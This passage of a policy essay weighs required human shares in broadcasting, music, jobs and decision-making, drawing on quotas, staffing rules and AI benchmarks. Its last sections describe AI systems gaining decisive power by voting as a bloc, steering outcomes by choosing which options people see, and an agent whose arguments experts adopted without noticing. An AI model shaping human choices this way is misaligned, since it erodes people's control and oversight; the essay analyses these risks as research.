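| French radio | Songs mostly in French | Broadcasting regulator, from play logs | About ten songs on repeat, and bursts of French songs early in the morning | More French airplay, and a wider range of songs after the 2016 cap |
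| Canadian radio | Songs with two of four Canadian elements | CRTC | Late-night blocks and montages of foreign hits | Income for songwriters, but apparently only a tenth of streaming |
| Korean cinemas | Days of Korean films | The government, effectively only from 2000 | Films of lower quality | An industry that kept growing after the cut in 2006 |
| Brazilian cinemas | Days of Brazilian films | Ancine | About half missed the target, and others may have used cheap early slots | Somewhat more screenings, with no clear gain in tickets |
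| Australian television | Hours of Australian programmes, later New Zealand ones too | Broadcasting regulator | Finished New Zealand programmes could count legally | The wider definition |
| EU television | Airtime for European works, without news or sport | National authorities | Repeats, swaps and cheap in-house shows | Little extra trade in programmes between members |
| EU streaming | Titles in the catalogue | National authorities | Old titles could fill the quota, or services could delete foreign ones | Too early to tell |

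## Can a human share be defined and checked in creative markets?

Officials can check a film's nationality from documents and a song's language by listening, but to enforce a human share, they must determine whether a person made the work. Canada's broadcasting regulator adopted a rule of this kind for television in November 2025, and the record industry announced its own for songs in July 2026.

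### Canada's points for human creators

The CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2025) sets out a new test for which programmes count as Canadian. A production earns points for each key creative position that a Canadian fills. The director, the screenwriter and the showrunner, who leads a series creatively, are worth two points each. The two lead performers, the composer, the picture editor and several others are worth one each. If Canadians own more than half of the copyright, the production needs 60 per cent of the points available for the positions it uses. If they own between 20 and 50 per cent, it needs 80 per cent.

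In the CRTC's example, a drama has seven positions worth nine points in total. If Canadians direct it, write it and play the first lead, it scores five out of nine (55.6 per cent) and fails. If the composer is also Canadian, it scores six (66.7 per cent) and passes.

Canada already had a points system for television. The CRTC now also takes the view that the positions counted in that system "should be filled and performed by humans", so a quota for Canadians has become partly a quota for people. It accepts AI as a tool but wants people to keep creative control.

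Unifor, a large union, and the Directors Guild of Canada had asked that AI serve only as a support tool, while broadcasters wanted freedom to automate tasks and cut costs. The Independent Broadcast Group argued that AI-made material should not affect a programme's status if the people using the tool were Canadian. Pelmorex, a weather broadcaster, wanted the same treatment for an AI-assisted avatar that its Canadian staff produced. At the extreme, that approach would let one Canadian with a good model replace a whole creative team. The CRTC backed the unions' principle but wrote no detailed rules, because it found no clear proposals in the evidence.

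The lack of detail leaves some large gaps. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026), a law firm's reading of the policy, a position that AI fills earns no points but doesn't disqualify the production. If a model wrote the script of the nine-point drama and Canadians did everything else, the drama would score seven out of nine. It would pass unless the CRTC decided that people had lost creative control. The firm points out that nobody yet knows how the CRTC will judge that.

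A producer might even score higher by using AI, because positions that a production doesn't use drop out of the calculation. Suppose the drama that failed had a foreign composer, and the producer replaces that composer with software. The policy doesn't specify whether the position would then count as used. If the CRTC counts it, the score stays at five out of nine. If not, the score rises to five out of eight, or 62.5 per cent, and the drama passes.

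Some programmes don't have to pass the points test. News that Canadian broadcasters produce themselves automatically counts as Canadian, so it isn't clear that the human requirement would stop a station from using a synthetic newsreader. A programme can also qualify through a federal tax-credit certificate, and World Law Group's *CRTC Releases New Definition of “Canadian program”* (2025) explains that the CRTC's policy left the requirements for that certificate unchanged.

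The new test may not be in force yet. In February 2026 the CRTC (2026) published draft regulations that would take effect on 1 September or on the day they are registered, whichever is later. It is unclear whether they have been registered, and the CRTC assesses applications under the old rules until they are. Producers have therefore had little or no time to show how they will respond.

### What uploads, streams and revenue measure

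Music has better figures on how much AI work competes with human work. Since January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used software to find AI-made tracks among new uploads. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports Deezer's estimate for April 2025, and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports those for early 2026. The newest are in Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives total uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks from that total gives the number of other tracks.

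| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Roughly 90,000 |

The last column hardly changes, so people were apparently uploading as much music as before, and the AI tracks were additional. The upload figures show how cheap music has become to make, but they are poor evidence that musicians have lost work.

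AI tracks receive only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks in bulk and have bots play them to collect royalties. If the 85 per cent figure is right, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

Apple Music has reportedly put AI's share of listening below 0.5 per cent too, even though more than a third of the tracks uploaded to it are wholly AI-made, according to *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) from IFPI, the record companies' global trade body. On these numbers, current listening would satisfy a law that reserved 90 per cent of it for human music.

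Deezer's figures don't show what listeners would choose if they had equal access to human and AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why their audience is small. A service that promoted AI tracks, perhaps because it paid less in royalties for them, could get a very different result. The figures also count AI tracks that the detection software misses as human.

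Revenue matters most to musicians, and fraud can reduce it even if nobody listens to AI music, because streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool. If a service shares €1 million equally among all streams and AI tracks have 3 per cent of them, the people who uploaded those tracks collect €30,000. If the service finds and removes the 85 per cent of AI streams that are fake, the rest earn about €4,600. Venable (2026), a law firm, argues that the main danger is the incentive AI music creates to combine mass uploads with fake plays, rather than its abundance. A human share would be an odd remedy for that, since better fraud detection would return most of the money.

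None of the three measures captures work that never reaches a streaming service. A games company that generates its own soundtrack with AI pays no composer and uploads nothing to Deezer. A study for CISAC, the international body for authors' and composers' societies, estimated that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a body that represents those creators, but it does address their income, which uploads and streams do not measure.

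### A person sings a song that a model wrote

On 10 July 2026, IFPI and seven other music organisations announced two voluntary labels for recordings. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI music is already here* reports that "AI-Generated" applies when generative AI produced all or most of a recording's creative elements, and that an AI lead vocal or key instrumental part is enough to qualify. "AI-Assisted" applies when people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI supplied some other expressive elements.

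Later that month, eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed rules for the charts. The former composer Steve Canfield describes them in the Hypebot opinion article *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). A recording made with generative AI can enter a chart only if the AI service was authorised and lawful, the track is "substantially human made", and there are no concerns about manipulated streams. IFPI began applying these conditions on 30 July to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia. The rules are private and don't create a human share in law, but they reserve the attention that a chart place brings for recordings that people mostly made.

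Suppose a model writes the words and melody of a song, and a person sings it with a human band. The industry's labels don't cover lyrics or composition, so the recording needs no label. The chart rules are less clear, because nobody has agreed how much the writing counts in deciding whether a track is "substantially human made". If chart compilers follow the labels, the song is eligible. A song that a person wrote and a model sang would be labelled "AI-Generated", and the compilers would probably bar it.

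Other schemes give more weight to the songwriting. Far Out's *Apple Music introduces AI “transparency” tags for AI music* describes separate tags for the track and the composition, which suppliers should use when AI made a "material portion" of either. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect royalties for North American songwriters, accept works that AI wrote in part but tell members not to register works it wrote entirely.

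| Scheme | A person sings a model's song | A model sings a person's song |
|---|---|---|
| Industry labels | No label | "AI-Generated" |
| Chart rules | Probably eligible | Probably barred |
| Apple Music's tags | Composition tag | Track tag |
| Songwriters' societies | Nobody should register it | The writer can register it |

The older Canadian test for radio songs would also accept the first song. If a Canadian sang it in a Canadian studio, it would earn two of the four points, no matter who or what wrote it.

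In January 2026, IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart as mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had directed the process. As Canfield observes in Hypebot, they defended the writing, which chart compilers cannot check, and not the vocal.

He thinks that is why the labels stop at the recording. Software can find traces of AI in audio, but it can't tell from a chord progression who or what wrote it. The reason is practical, but stopping there protects singers and players much better than songwriters. If the aim is to keep human experience in the music, the labels arguably have their priorities reversed, since a song's words convey more about life than the choice of who sings them.

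### Checking who made a song

Listeners are not much help in checking whether music is human-made. In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer and played them two AI songs and one human song. 97 per cent couldn't tell which was which. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, people who tossed a coin for each song would have passed one time in eight, so a pass rate of 3 per cent is worse than chance. That suggests that the AI songs Ipsos chose sounded particularly human, or that the human one didn't. A test with only three songs can't show how well people would do with music in general, but it is strong evidence that some AI music passes as human.

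Software does far better. Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in every 10,000 human ones. At June 2026 volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than ten human ones. The few musicians affected would need a way to appeal, but a regulator could accept those error rates.

Deezer's detector looks for inaudible artefacts that AI models leave in the audio they produce. It was built to recognise the output of popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer reports progress on recognising music from generators it has no examples of. Its error rates are for tracks made wholly by AI. Tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). If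 a person plays and sings an AI-composed song from scratch, the recording has none of these artefacts. Better detectors may therefore lead people who want to cheat to record human performances of AI songs.

The alternative is to keep records of how people made a work. Music companies can already attach information about AI use to a track through a data standard from the industry consortium DDEX. Spotify recommends the standard but doesn't require it, according to The Citizen's *Spotify pushes AI transparency with new music labelling rules*. The people with the most to hide are the least likely to disclose their use of AI. A certificate for human work gives honest musicians a better reason to take part. One such scheme, Humanable, accepts songs made with editing software but not with generative AI, according to *Standing up for humans in the music industry*, an interview from the trademark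 association INTA. But someone can still fake a convincing draft by copying out a model's lyrics by hand.

A quota for human-written songs would also create a market for people willing to put their names to songs written by models. Suppose a songwriter charges $2,000 for a song, while someone else will sign a model's song for $100. The fake is cheap and inspectors will hardly ever catch it, so under the cheating condition even a small profit gap makes cheating worthwhile. The CRTC can demand contracts and affidavits when it checks a programme, but all of them could be in order, because the nominal author is a real person with a real contract and a real payment. An affidavit does at least require someone to tell a serious lie, which a disgruntled colleague could later expose.

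The CRTC has a better test for actors. It identifies the lead performers by their billing, pay and screen time, so a producer can't earn the points by giving Canadians minor roles. It determines who wrote a script by examining the on-screen credits, including those of story editors and consultants. That may reveal a foreign writer, but a producer can use a model without crediting it.

Much of the time, people will be able to claim a human contribution without lying. A songwriter who asks a model for twenty choruses, picks one and changes a line has done some of the work, and so has one who writes everything and asks the model for a rhyme. A regulator would have to decide how much human work is enough, and reasonable people would disagree even with a complete record of both sessions. The songwriters' societies avoid most of this problem by refusing only works that are entirely AI-made, but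 under that rule the songwriter who changed one line qualifies.

A regulator could enforce a human share of recorded performances fairly well today, at least against wholly AI-made tracks. It could not reliably enforce one for songwriting or scripts, where it would have to trust what people declare.

### Would audiences choose human work anyway?

A human share would be unnecessary if audiences cared enough about human work to keep paying for it. Surveys give this view some support. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of people want labels on all AI music, including AI-assisted music, and that 69 per cent think wholly AI-made music threatens musicians' livelihoods. Sixty per cent would keep such tracks out of the main charts, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. In the United States, the data company Luminate found in July 2026 that generative AI made 38 per cent of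 people less interested in a piece of music and 28 per cent more interested, as Hypebot reports.

The preference also has some influence on companies. Record companies think listeners care enough about human artists to make labelling worthwhile. Deezer tries to keep AI music away from listeners, though no law requires it to, and advertises these efforts. By October, it had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

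But listeners can act on a preference for human music only if they know what they are hearing. In the November 2026 survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no wholly AI-made music. In Deezer's internal data, 57 per cent of people had some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31 per cent would have AI music in their playlists while believing they had none. The survey covered eight countries and the internal data presumably covers Deezer's customers, so the true overlap could differ. Many of these people may have only one such track, but they chose to keep it, which suggests they liked it well enough when they didn't know its origin.

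Someone who defends audience choice could answer that this calls for compulsory labels rather than a quota. Labels would work well for wholly AI-made recordings, which software can identify. They would work less well for songwriting, because nobody could verify them. Listeners' preference for human work would then protect singers, whom they can see, but songwriters would lose work.

Luminate's figures also suggest a divided market. If 28 per cent of people find AI music more interesting, and roughly a third don't mind either way, AI could take a large part of the audience while a committed minority kept buying human work. That might sustain famous artists with loyal fans, but it would do much less for composers of background music, because few listeners know or care who wrote it.

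Listeners' behavior will be more informative than their answers to Ipsos. In December 2026, Deezer plans to introduce a switch that removes wholly AI-made songs from search results. How many people use it will be some of the first good evidence of how much listeners value human music when avoiding AI music takes almost no effort. The switch won't affect AI-assisted tracks, so someone who turns it on could still hear songs that a model wrote.

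## Would human shares of work keep people economically necessary?

Required human shares are easier to check for jobs than for songs, but it is less clear what they preserve. A job can give someone an income, keep up a skill, and let workers win better terms by threatening to stop work. Older hiring quotas and staffing rules are fairly good evidence that a legal minimum can protect some people's income for a time. They preserved skill only in a few cases, where the job involved real work or training. They provide little evidence that a legally required job gives its holder bargaining power.

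The best-known forecast of such rules for AI comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas* reports Gartner's prediction that by 2032 at least 30 per cent of the world's top economies will introduce "certified human quotas", its term for human shares of work. If "top" means the 20 largest, six countries would be enough. Gartner made the forecast in October 2025 at a conference for human resources managers, who would need advice on proving compliance. Krasniewska, a Gartner vice president, mentioned a ruling by Australia's High Court as a possible precedent. The ruling, as summarised in Briefly's *In the AI age, there's a new frontier in workplace diversity*, does not set a quota but lets a tribunal investigate whether an employer could have redeployed workers before making them redundant.

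ASE's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* reports critics' worry that human quotas would be hard to measure. The worry is reasonable, because a quota for citizens or disabled people is a share of the workforce, but AI systems aren't on the payroll. One model might run as a single agent or as ten thousand copies, so it isn't obvious how to count the total workforce when 30 per cent of it must be human. A law could instead set a human share of spending, or it could require a number of people for each physical thing, such as one driver per truck. Several American states have tried to pass laws of the second kind.

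### A driver in every driverless truck

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* in May 2026. The bill would have let a commercial truck drive itself only if a person with a commercial driver's licence sat inside, watched it and intervened when necessary. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each offence, so the tenth would have cost $512,000. Unlike a fixed fine, it would soon have exceeded whatever a company saved by running driverless trucks every day. The House passed the bill by 59 votes to 4 and the Senate by 27 to 8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 28 May.

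Polis and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have each vetoed such bills twice, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025, and one that Alaska's House passed unanimously in 2026 stalled in the Senate. In a veto statement quoted by the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, Newsom noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. In April 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let manufacturers apply to test and deploy these vehicles, according to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026). The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the department that August.

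Newsom did sign the law that requires human staff in public schools. Few districts were probably close to running a school without teachers, whereas driverless trucks already carry freight between Dallas and Houston. Two bills don't establish a pattern, but a required human share may be easiest to pass where employers weren't about to replace people anyway.

Truck companies could gain a lot by removing drivers. Jenkins cites a University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35 per cent. A state that required a driver would give up much of that saving while its neighbours kept it. The state might also lose the power to require one, because a US House committee has advanced a transport bill that includes parts of a plan to override such state laws.

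The Colorado bill would have expired in September 2031, after the head of the state patrol reported on its effects on safety. It required no report on jobs, although the Teamsters describe driverless trucks as an "existential threat to the livelihoods" of their members. Supporters who defend a human share as a safety measure will struggle to keep it if the machines turn out to be safe without people, a problem American railway workers had for decades.

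### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but American railways kept employing firemen on them for about half a century. Presidential Emergency Board 208's *Report to the President* (1985) covers this history. President Reagan had asked the board to investigate a dispute that threatened to stop the railways.

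In February 1937 the firemen's union and most railways agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel, apart from light engines in railway yards. The large railways then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, so the agreement covered about one locomotive in 200. Six of the nine companies on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. The firemen could stop almost every train in the country, because steam engines couldn't run without them. The firemen therefore won the rule when it cost the railways very little and the union's bargaining position was strong.

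The union struck selected railways for six days in 1950 to get a second fireman on some diesels, and got an agreement that required a fireman on all locomotives, with four exceptions. In 1956 the railways proposed to end the requirement for freight and yard work, but the union refused. After studying this and other work rules for 13 months, a presidential commission concluded in 1962 that the railways were required to employ thousands of firemen "who are not essential to the safety or efficiency" of their operations.

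The two sides still couldn't agree, and a national strike loomed. In August 1963 Congress passed a law sending the dispute to binding arbitration. The *PEB 177 Report*, by a later Presidential Emergency Board, called it the first law to impose arbitration to prevent a nationwide rail strike.

About 30,000 firemen's jobs were at stake. The arbitrators found that safety required few or none of them, but they let the union keep 10 per cent of the freight and yard jobs in each district. The newest firemen left with severance pay. Those with two to ten years' service kept their rights to the work unless the railway moved them to a comparable job. If it did, it had to guarantee their earnings for five years.

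In 1985 the panel recommended removing about 5,000 firemen's jobs by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. The railways had finished switching from steam to diesel 26 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The rule worked well as income protection. It kept tens of thousands of people in work during the change, and when the railways removed jobs, many firemen had a claim to compensation or another post.

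The job also kept some value as training. A United Transportation Union agreement required each railway to run a programme to train firemen hired after July 1972 as locomotive engineers (train drivers). The union cited this in 1985, arguing that engineers came from the ranks of the firemen. However, a railway could train engineers without putting a fireman on every train.

The firemen's bargaining power is harder to credit to the rule. In 1985 the other groups in the union accepted a national settlement, but the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 votes to 43. The union's constitution gave each group a veto, so a dispute over some 5,000 jobs led to a threatened strike by 67,000 workers. If the firemen had walked out alone, most trains could presumably have kept running. They had influence largely because they belonged to the same union as conductors and brakemen, whom the railways still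 needed. The last few people in an almost fully automated company would have no colleagues whom the company still needed.

### What hiring quotas added to payrolls

The firemen already had their jobs when the technology changed. Hiring quotas test whether a law can make firms hire people they had chosen not to employ. One of the largest quota programmes, Nitaqat ("bands"), began in Saudi Arabia in 2011, when foreigners held about 90 per cent of private jobs outside the oil industry and many young Saudis were out of work. *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017) studied the programme using the government's records.

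Nitaqat covered private firms with at least ten employees and sorted them into colour bands by the share of Saudis in their workforce. The cut-offs depended on industry and size. A medium-sized construction firm was red below 2 per cent, yellow from 2 to 6, green from 6 to 28 and platinum above that. Such a firm with five Saudis and 95 foreigners was yellow, and to reach green it needed to hire more Saudis or employ fewer foreigners.

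The government punished firms by restricting their access to foreign workers rather than relying on fines. It stopped red firms from renewing their foreign workers' visas, restricted renewals for yellow firms, and let those workers move to green or platinum firms without their employer's consent. The penalty grew with a firm's dependence on foreign workers. A comparable penalty for failing to meet a required human share would be losing the right to use some AI systems, which would most hurt the firms with the strongest reason to break the rule.

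Peck compared firms below the green cut-off with similar firms just above it. These are the estimated effects over the programme's first 16 months, with 90 per cent margins of error in brackets.

| | Saudi jobs | Foreign workers' jobs | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firms | +63,000 (−57,000 to +184,000) | −934,000 (−1,143,000 to −724,000) | −11,000 (−12,000 to −9,000) |
| New firms | +30,000 (+15,000 to +45,000) | +72,000 (+23,000 to +121,000) | Not estimated |

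The first figure is so uncertain that the true effect on existing firms could be zero. It also depends on the comparison group, and rose to 258,000 when Peck used all green firms, including those that may have lost Saudi staff to firms below the cut-off. Evidence from firms close to the cut-off is firmer. Those just below it hired about one extra Saudi for every four they needed, while those just above it hired no extra Saudis. The quota clearly changed hiring, but probably by much less than the 250,000 jobs that the labour ministry claimed for the first year.

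Over the period, the programme raised the share of firms that closed from 19 to 28 per cent, although some firms counted as closed may only have re-registered under another name or shrunk below ten employees. The extra closures came mainly from firms that had employed no Saudis, and Peck found no significant effect among firms that already had at least one. Hiring the first Saudi seems to have been the expensive step, because a firm had to learn how to recruit Saudis and, if it wanted to hire women, build separate workspaces for them. A company that started with AI agents and almost no staff might face a similar obstacle under a required human share.

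Austria requires firms to employ one disabled person for every 25 other workers or pay a monthly levy for each place left empty. *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?* (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2013) estimated the levy's effect on firms with exactly 25 non-disabled workers, the size at which it starts to apply. The levy raised the number of disabled workers at these firms by 12 per cent, or about one extra worker for every 25 firms. Some firms adjusted their size to avoid the levy, but the paper still found a positive effect after accounting for this.

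The effect was small partly because the levy was low. It reached €206 a month in 2006, or 6.3 per cent of an average salary, according to an earlier draft (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2009, *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*). The levy had more effect on firms that paid low wages, where €206 was a larger share of a worker's cost. Austria also had too few registered disabled workers for every firm to comply, since they made up about 2 per cent of employees and the quota was 4 per cent.

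The draft also traced who held the extra jobs. About half already worked for the firm when they registered as disabled, 42 per cent had worked for another firm, and only 8 per cent had been out of work. These results are disappointing if the aim is to bring people into employment. But a human share would mainly aim to keep people in jobs they already have, so the workers who were already at the firm may count as a success if they would otherwise have been dismissed.

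Japan's experience suggests that such gains can fade. Its firms pay a levy of 50,000 yen a month for each disabled worker they are short of the quota, and in 2015 the government extended this levy to firms with 101 to 200 employees. Matsumoto's *Disability Employment Making Progress at SMEs* reports that firms near the 100-employee line then employed 0.2 to 0.3 more disabled people on average, when the quota required about two, but that the effect weakened within about seven years. It also cites *Economic consequences of employment quota system for disabled people* (Mori and Sakamoto, 2018), which found a larger effect of 0.8 to 0.9 workers at firms with 300 to 1,000 employees. The government has kept raising the quota, most recently to 2.7 per cent in July 2026, although fewer than half of companies had met the previous rate (Jiji Press, *Japan Firms Face Need to Improve Jobs for Disabled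 Workers*).

Researchers disagree about whether hiring quotas harm firms and other workers. Brazil requires disabled people to make up at least 2 per cent of the workforce in firms with more than 100 employees, rising to 5 per cent in the largest. In the podcast *The Effects of Disability Hiring Quotas* (Szerman and Phillips, 2024), the economist Christiane Szerman describes finding that enforcement raised disabled people's employment and earnings, with no sign of lower profits or harm to other workers. *Employment and Welfare Effects of the Quota for Disabled Workers in Brazil* (2023) also finds that more disabled people got jobs, but that firms shrank, fewer non-disabled people had work, and overall welfare fell.

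Szerman's more hopeful result has an explanation that would not apply to AI. In her survey, Brazilian employers were 22 per cent less likely to be interested in a candidate described as disabled than in an otherwise identical candidate, even when the disability had no effect on the work. If firms reject productive people out of prejudice, a quota can make them hire workers whose output is worth their wages. But a firm that replaces an accountant with software because the software is cheaper is not acting out of prejudice, so forcing it to keep the accountant will cost it money.

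### Paid places without much work

All these studies count registered employees, who may not be doing any useful work. Peck mentions reports that some Saudi firms paid citizens a minimum wage just to register their national identity numbers with the company. Nobody knows how many of the new jobs were like this. Managers in a survey that Peck cites also worried that firms were hiring Saudis to meet the quota rather than for meaningful work.

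A person paid only so that a firm can count their identity number toward its required human share gains an income, much as if the government had taxed the firm and paid them a benefit. But they learn nothing, and the firm's output would be the same if they stayed at home. Because this is the cheapest way to comply, it would also give the firm an advantage over competitors that pay people to do real work.

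Japan has a more elaborate version. Agencies there rent out small farms and satellite offices where companies can place their disabled employees, which lets a company meet its quota without finding work for them in its own business. DINF's *Publication of Survey Results of Business Agencies of Companies Employing Persons with Disabilities* records that in 2023 the labour ministry found 23 such agencies with 125 workplaces, 91 of them farms. At least 6,568 people worked at these sites. That is about 1 per cent of the disabled people Japanese companies employed two years later, so most companies evidently met their obligations in other ways. Some of the workers may value the farm work. But a bank that meets its quota by employing people to grow vegetables does not depend on them to run its banking business.

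Even when the work is real, a quota may create mostly junior jobs. Szerman found that Brazilian firms hired disabled people mainly into low-paid jobs and preferred candidates with milder disabilities. *Diversity and/or Inclusion?* found that after Brazil tightened enforcement in 2012, disabled workers' jobs became more stable, but those already employed fell further behind other workers in pay and their careers slowed. Firms got credit toward the quota for employing disabled people, but no extra credit for promoting them.

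Nitaqat gave some firms a lasting ability to employ people they had not employed before. *Participating More* (King Faisal Center for Research and Islamic Studies, 2019) summarises a 2019 lecture in which Peck reported that the quotas encouraged firms to invest in their capacity to employ women. Some previously all-male firms hired many women at once, then kept increasing the share of women among their hires. This is the infant-industry argument applied to employers. The quotas had this effect because the women were good at the jobs and remained so. With AI, an employer might learn how to use people well and still find a few years later that software does the same work for less.

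### How fast the comparison moves

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly that can happen. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real remote freelance projects that people had been paid to do. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

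The projects are self-contained and digital, while most jobs involve colleagues, customers or physical work, so the result doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs. A client also needs someone to recognise the 59 per cent of results that fall short. But the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about 13 months, whereas diesels took more than twenty years to go from one in 200 American locomotives to nearly all of them.

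A levy that works at the start of such a change may have no effect by the end. Austria's levy of €206 a month implies an average salary of about €3,270. A firm that cares only about cost will keep a person to avoid the levy if the extra cost is below €206 a month. If software can do the same job for half the salary, keeping the person costs an extra €1,635 a month, about eight times the levy. If the software is also faster or better, keeping the person can reduce profit by more than their whole salary.

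A staffing rule such as one driver per truck doesn't have to be adjusted in this way, because it sets a number of people, not a price. But the pressure to repeal it grows as the machines improve. The railways faced that pressure for decades while diesels gradually replaced steam. Colorado's legislators gave the state patrol until November 2030 to report on the state's rule, more than four times as long as the index took to climb from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent.

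## Does requiring people in decisions give them real influence?

A law can require people to take part in decisions instead of reserving jobs for them. Such a law would need far fewer people than a staffing minimum such as one driver per truck, because one official can sign thousands of decisions a month. It also addresses influence more directly, since a job gives its holder influence only if the employer depends on the work. But people who only approve what a machine has prepared tend to follow it, and some barely look at it. The best evidence that a reserved place can bring real power comes from village councils in India, where the reserved place was council leader.

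### Who can settle a question

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to model human influence. A group that can settle an outcome is called a decisive coalition, and it is minimal if losing any member would end that power. The model tracks which groups are decisive, how large the minimal coalitions are, and how many of their members are people.

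Suppose three people and two AI systems decide by simple majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Minimal coalition | If all five vote independently | If the two AI systems always vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1 | 1 |
| Two people and one AI system | 6 | 0 |
| One person and both AI systems | 3 | 3 |

Two copies of the same model will probably vote alike. If they do, nobody can get one's vote without the other's, so the six coalitions in the middle row never form. The two AI systems then need only one person to win, while the people must all agree to win without them.

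If each person is equally likely to favour either of two options, the AI pair's choice wins seven times in eight, losing only when all three people oppose it. The option most of the people want wins only five times in eight, although people hold 60 per cent of the votes.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people can lose influence. First, organisations can remove people from decisions, which is called disenfranchisement in their model. If a committee shrinks from five people to three, the smallest group that can settle a question falls from three people to two, even if no AI system takes a seat. Second, organisations can give AI systems decision-making power of their own. Third, they can let AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide.

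In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A committee of five would reach this state if AI systems held three seats and always voted the same way. A human dictator would also fit the definition, so counting coalitions is of little use without knowing who is in them.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he expects such a state to be hard to leave because the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. He and Moon therefore want organisations to track their decisive coalitions over time and test whether they could still restore human decision-making.

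They propose a minimum human presence in the coalitions rather than on the committee, and leave the level to each field, depending on what makes its decisions legitimate and reversible. In the example, a rule could require at least two people on the winning side, so the AI pair could no longer win with only one person's help. But three times in eight, one person would side with the AI systems and two would oppose them, and neither side could win. The result would then be the status quo or whatever default the committee's rules set, so choosing the default would also be a source of power.

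### Who chooses the options

Now suppose the AI systems lose their seats and the three people have all the votes. They have money for a clinic, a school or a road, and an AI planning system picks two of these projects for them to vote on. These are their preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | School | Road |
| Ben | School | Road | Clinic |
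| Chloe | Road | Clinic | School |

If the planning system offers the clinic and the school, the clinic wins by two votes to one. The school beats the road by the same margin, and the road beats the clinic. The system can therefore get any of the three projects built without casting a vote, by choosing which two to offer.

The system has even more power if it can leave out an option that everyone wants. Suppose all three people would prefer a library, but the system drops it as too expensive. They will choose one of the remaining projects, and the minutes will record that people cast every vote.

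Counting seats doesn't measure control over which options reach the ballot, because it covers only the votes on those that do. An analyst who included the library would find that even three unanimous people cannot get it, so they are not decisive for it. But the analyst would have to know that the library had been possible. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux calls this kind of control practically invisible because people don't know about the options they never see.

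A right to add options would help people who already have ideas, but it would do less for those who rely on AI to find out what is possible.

### Experts who follow the agent

An AI system can have much of the same effect without hiding anything. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy caused. Each worked with an AI coding agent to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the service.

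The analysts faced four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent argued honestly for its side and had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side.

The analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed switched 60 per cent of the time. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 per cent of them repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

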